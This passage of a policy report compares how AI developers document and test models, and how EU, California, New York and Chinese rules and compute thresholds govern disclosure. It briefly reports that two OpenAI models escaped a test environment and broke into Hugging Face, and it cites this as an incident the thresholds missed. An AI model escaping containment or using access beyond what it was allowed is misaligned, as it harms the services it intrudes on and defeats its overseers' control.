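| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October 2026) | Launch post with a section on hacking | Hacking | Scores before and after the cut | Unclear | Unclear |
| V4 Pro 0813 (DeepSeek, August 2026) | Unclear | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control, by Concordia AI | Both, from Concordia AI | Yes | Concordia AI, 15 weeks after release |

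Hacking is the only risk tested in every case. Hacking tests are easier to automate than tests for biological weapons, and fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks had grown by 2026. The amount of published evidence on biological risk varies much more between models.

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all judge an open release partly by what it adds to models that people can already download. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is available. But if every developer applies this rule in turn, it permits many small increases in danger that nobody has judged as a whole. The least careful developer also influences the rest, because one poorly tested release raises the baseline for everybody.

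Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling was easier to use or adapt for harm. DeepSeek's plan to record cumulative risk addresses this more directly, if the record affects decisions. Moonshot's stated aim appears looser than either, because it refers to the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. A model could exceed every open-weight competitor and still fall short of the best closed models. DeepSeek would put that model in L2 and require extra work, while Moonshot's aim alone would not rule it out.

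Releasing a model in stages gives outsiders time to object. Moonshot left about 11 days between the launch of Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights, and the two governments used that time. Thinking Machines recommends a longer sequence, in which a small group gets access first, then the public through a monitored service, and finally everyone through the weights. It would also let vetted users retrain a model on the company's servers, where the company can still watch for misuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should be enough to move from one stage to the next.

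Followers that test for dangerous capabilities may still disclose little about their training data. Mozilla compared 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the open-source definition for AI requires. The definition requires enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but developers don't have to publish the data itself. Inkling's brief data document suggests that a new American company with a serious testing programme can fall short of this standard as easily as other developers.

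### Late and missing documents from leading labs

The leading labs have not always published safety documents on time either. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, in early February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI, one of the borderline companies, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a card.

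These delays were shorter than DeepSeek's delays of eight months for R1 and 15 weeks for V4 Pro. They also mattered less, because the models were closed and their developers could still have withdrawn them. A developer that publishes weights has a stronger reason to finish the report before release.

Followers could use OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model, more often than the leading labs can. Most of their models are behind the frontier, and a full set of weapons tests for each would be expensive and often pointless. But a developer needs some measurement to know that a model is safely behind, and readers can check this only if the developer publishes the comparison. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss and published the results. A follower with less money could publish a shorter version that lists the models it used for comparison, the scores, and whether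 it had removed the refusals before testing.

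## Which developers are required to document their models

DeepSeek and Thinking Machines largely decided for themselves what to publish about their models and when. Since 2023, promises and laws have limited that choice for some developers. The laws set the strictest requirements for developers with the largest models, and several of the required documents go to a regulator rather than to the public.

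### Promises made in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, and Apple followed in 2024. One commitment was to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety tests, limitations, effects on society, and suitable and unsuitable uses. This applied only to models more powerful than the best models of mid-2023, such as GPT-4, so it did not require reports from companies whose models did not exceed that level.

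Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about all eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The scores measure public disclosure, so a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it.

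The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, reached further beyond the leading labs. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The signatories included Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025.

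METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025. They included the three leading labs, as well as Meta, Amazon and xAI. Only six of the 14 followers had published one: Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. A company could keep its promise to publish a framework and still release a model with a card that contained little information.

Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul. In December 2024, they were among 17 Chinese companies that signed separate safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance.

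### What the EU requires of every general-purpose model

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

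The developer of such a model has four documentation duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, for regulators to request
- to give information to companies that build products on the model
- to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training data

The EU's voluntary code of practice combines the first two duties in a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. It shows whether each item is meant for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or business customers. No item is meant for the public, though the code encourages companies to consider publishing what they can. A completed form can therefore contain much more than a Hugging Face card, but people who download the model may not see it.

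Only the summary of training data has to be public. Developers use the Commission's template to list the main public datasets, the types of private data, and the internet domains that supplied the most text. Most developers list the top 10% of domains they collected from, while small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers also name any commercially available models that generated synthetic training data. Naming these models would fill part of the gap in provenance that Chae and colleagues found on model cards.

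Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public data summary. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. The exemption therefore rewards permissive licences, which can weaken a developer's own use policy, as in Alibaba's case.

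### Safety reports to Brussels

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also add models below that threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

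Companies that follow the code's safety chapter write two documents. The first, a Safety and Security Framework, sets out how the company manages risk, much like the safety frameworks described earlier. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must also name who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The second, a Model Report, covers the tests and safeguards for a particular model and the reasons for releasing it.

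Both documents go to the AI Office. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This lets a company show its worst results to a regulator without publishing details that might help attackers. But a business choosing between two models may not see the report for either.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) adds that companies building on a model can now complain if its developer gives them inadequate documentation. Employees have their own confidential channel.

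The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The EU has since postponed some rules for high-risk AI systems, but those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

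Regulators can also depend on public documents. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It relies more on public documents than the EU law does, but it covers fewer companies. The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run.

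Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company, which is less than a good model card contains.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Each of their transparency reports must summarize their tests for catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company can put all this in its usual system card. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain in general terms what it removed and why. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

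SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, and the law treats making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it. However, the California Legislature exempted reports of safety incidents, and of risks from a company's internal use of its models, from the state's public records law.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. Lawmakers cut much of the checking during negotiations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed an independent audit requirement that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns.

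New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It uses SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and requires large developers to publish frameworks. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois as the third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

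California may extend its rules. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The governor has already signed two bills that prepare for these standards, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a public register of AI auditors.

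### Filing and disclosure in China

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models behind them. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most chatbots. Officials can also ask for the sources, scale and types of training data, the labelling rules and an explanation of how the algorithm works.

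The technical standard behind the filing requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions across 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and show a refusal rate of at least 95%. The risks mainly concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information, and the standard does not require a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

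The full assessment goes to officials and is not made public. The regulator publishes the names of approved services and their providers, and companies must post short descriptions of each service's purpose, limitations and underlying algorithms. The rules exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so it is unclear whether publishing weights requires a filing.

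| Rule | Developers covered | Public documents | Documents for officials or customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, for models beyond the mid-2023 frontier | Report with each significant release | None specified |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Safety framework | More detail for trusted parties such as governments |
| EU, general-purpose models | Usually above 10²³ operations | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, with exemptions for open source |
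| EU, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ operations | Summaries of safety reports where necessary | Full framework and Model Report |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ operations | Basic transparency report | Incident reports |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Also above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and summary of risk tests | Incident reports and internal-use assessments |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Safety framework and reports | Incident reports within 72 hours |
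| China | Public services that can influence opinion | Short description of the service | Security assessment and filing |

### Three developers under the rules

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek-V3 required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A large Chinese developer that offers a model of the same size in the EU under the MIT licence must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it doesn't have to produce a safety report.

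DeepSeek would lose the EU's open-source exemption if its next model took a little over three times as much computing power as DeepSeek-V3. The EU would then require tests, a risk assessment and full technical documentation. California's threshold is about 30 times the computing power used for DeepSeek-V3. In China, the company would have to file its chatbot with regulators, but the assessment would remain private. DeepSeek's new policy promises an evaluation summary with every general-purpose model, which is more than these laws would make it publish about a model of this size.

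A small European company that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens uses about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. This is above the EU's guideline for general-purpose models and far below every other threshold. If the company keeps the weights private, it has all four basic duties. If it releases the model under a free licence, it only needs a copyright policy and a data summary with the shorter list of domains. It doesn't have to run safety tests in either case.

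An individual who fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have to document it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit for modifying it would be 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸, or one 50,000th of the limit. Someone who exceeded the limit would have to document only the modification.

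California's law also leaves out this person, because a frontier developer must have used the required computing power itself. The same goes for people who merge or compress models. These rules depend on how much computing power a change took rather than on what it did. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little computing power, and the person who does it has no duty to mention it on the model card.

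### What Anthropic's figures mean for the thresholds

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used far fewer. Most releases from a leading lab therefore seem to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

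Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after the initial run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure therefore covers the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that California counts. It remains unclear how Anthropic treats a model that continues the training of an earlier one. California's definition would include the computing power that went into the earlier model, so several modest updates could add up to more than 10²⁶. The EU's guidelines also include the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

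A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be at eight times the EU's threshold, so Anthropic would have to give the EU a safety report. In California the model would not count as a frontier model, and Anthropic could release it without a transparency report. The company would still need a published safety framework if it had trained any model large enough to count as one. It probably has, since Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all", and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above California's threshold.

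McCandlish drew a similar conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Much recent progress has come from better algorithms, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and expects the change to affect it more than most of them.

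McCandlish also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a case that a threshold of 10²⁶ had missed. According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The official could have meant the threshold for computing power or the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires death or injury for some kinds of incident. If the official meant the legal definition, lowering the compute threshold alone would not have led to a report.

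Efficiency matters even more for followers because they can use methods that others discovered. The commenter on LessWrong supposes that an older model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. A follower could then match that model with about 10²⁶ operations. If methods keep improving, later developers can reach the same abilities while staying well below California's threshold, and eventually below Europe's.

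Compute is still a useful legal test because a company can estimate it before training and a regulator does not need to agree on what counts as dangerous. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Capability tests would measure the risk more directly, but somebody has to run them before anyone knows whether the duty applies. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

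### NIST's draft standard

Thresholds determine which developers have to document their models, and a technical standard could specify what the documents contain. NIST has been working with outside contributors on an early text, called a "zero draft", which it intends to pass to formal standards bodies. The September 2025 version has one template for datasets and another for models, with appendices for further detail. Nobody has to use it, but regulators and buyers could later require a standard based on it.

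Bajcsy and Keyrouz, both of NIST, compared the templates with cards on Hugging Face. Their first test was very lenient, requiring only that at least one heading in a card roughly match a heading in the draft. Among 39 of the most popular models, 54% passed for the model template and 56% for the dataset template. Among 92 models with between 1 and 100,000 downloads, 35% passed for each template. Stricter matching lowered the figures for the model template to 44% for the popular models and 29% for the others.

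The researchers then compared the templates' vocabulary with that of all 1.58 million cards. Of the draft's 305 distinct words, 277 also appeared on cards, but the frequencies differed considerably. The similarity score was 0.447, where 1 means identical proportions. Bajcsy and Keyrouz describe this as an angle of about 45 degrees between the two vocabularies, but 0.447 corresponds to about 63 degrees, which is a weaker match.

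Their list of 28 words that supposedly appear on none of the 1.58 million cards is hard to believe, because it includes "available", "number", "benchmarks" and "capabilities". Chae and colleagues' keyword search matched hundreds of popular cards with terms that included "capabilities". The list is probably the result of an error in processing the text.

In two mixed samples, models whose cards shared more words with the draft standard were somewhat more popular, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. There was no relationship among the most popular models (−0.04). The samples were small, and as with card length, a correlation does not show that adopting the standard would attract users.

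The platform is still far from any standard, as about 1.52 million of the 2.31 million models had no tag for the task they perform. The researchers plan to update the templates from existing cards, which would keep the standard close to what developers already do. But existing cards usually omit safety tests, so the updated templates could omit them too.

### Disclosure before and after a legal duty

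There is some evidence that the largest companies disclosed more once the laws applied. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and linked it to the law. But the company had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, so the main change was that an existing practice became a duty.

Meta and xAI are more informative because neither had published risk results for its early 2025 model. By June 2026, with the EU and California laws in force, both had published some for newer models, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none. One would expect this pattern if California's public reporting requirement had an effect, because the duty to publish risk tests applies only to very large models from companies with high revenue.

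Other explanations are possible. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, before California's law existed, and both companies had faced criticism for missing documents. The evidence also comes from two scorecards, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, which measured different things. The EU's effect is harder to see because a company such as Mistral could be sending full reports to the AI Office without publishing them.

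On 1 September 2025, the day new Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect, DeepSeek published an explanation of how its models work and how it trains them. The timing suggests that regulation prompted the explanation, although the rules were mainly about labels.

### Whether to exempt small developers

Cost is a large part of the case for exempting small developers. A student who uploads a fine-tuned classifier can't pay biologists to test it, as a company with $500 million in revenue can, and the classifier may pose no danger that such tests could find. Most models on Hugging Face have hardly any users, and requiring every uploader to document their models would create millions of documents for offices as small as the EU's 36-person unit to check. Some developers would stop sharing their work, and others might submit filler, since many already leave the placeholders in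 Hugging Face's template untouched.

But a developer's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. If a new company with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California would require only the basic report, with no risk results. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Waiting to legislate is riskier when models have open weights, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

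Chae and colleagues want baseline disclosure regardless of who developed a model or how popular it is. Their several-page safety card would be a heavy burden for a hobbyist, but a baseline could be much shorter. An uploader could name the original model, state what changed, and list any safety tests or write that there were none. That takes a few minutes, and users would then know whether the original developer's results still apply.

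The arguments for exemption are strong for hobbyists but weak for well-funded companies that release models close to the frontier. A revenue test distinguishes the two groups poorly, and a compute threshold works only if it is updated as training methods improve. For hobbyists, a short form on Hugging Face would be easier to enforce than a legal duty on each person, because the platform could refuse an upload until the uploader completed the form.
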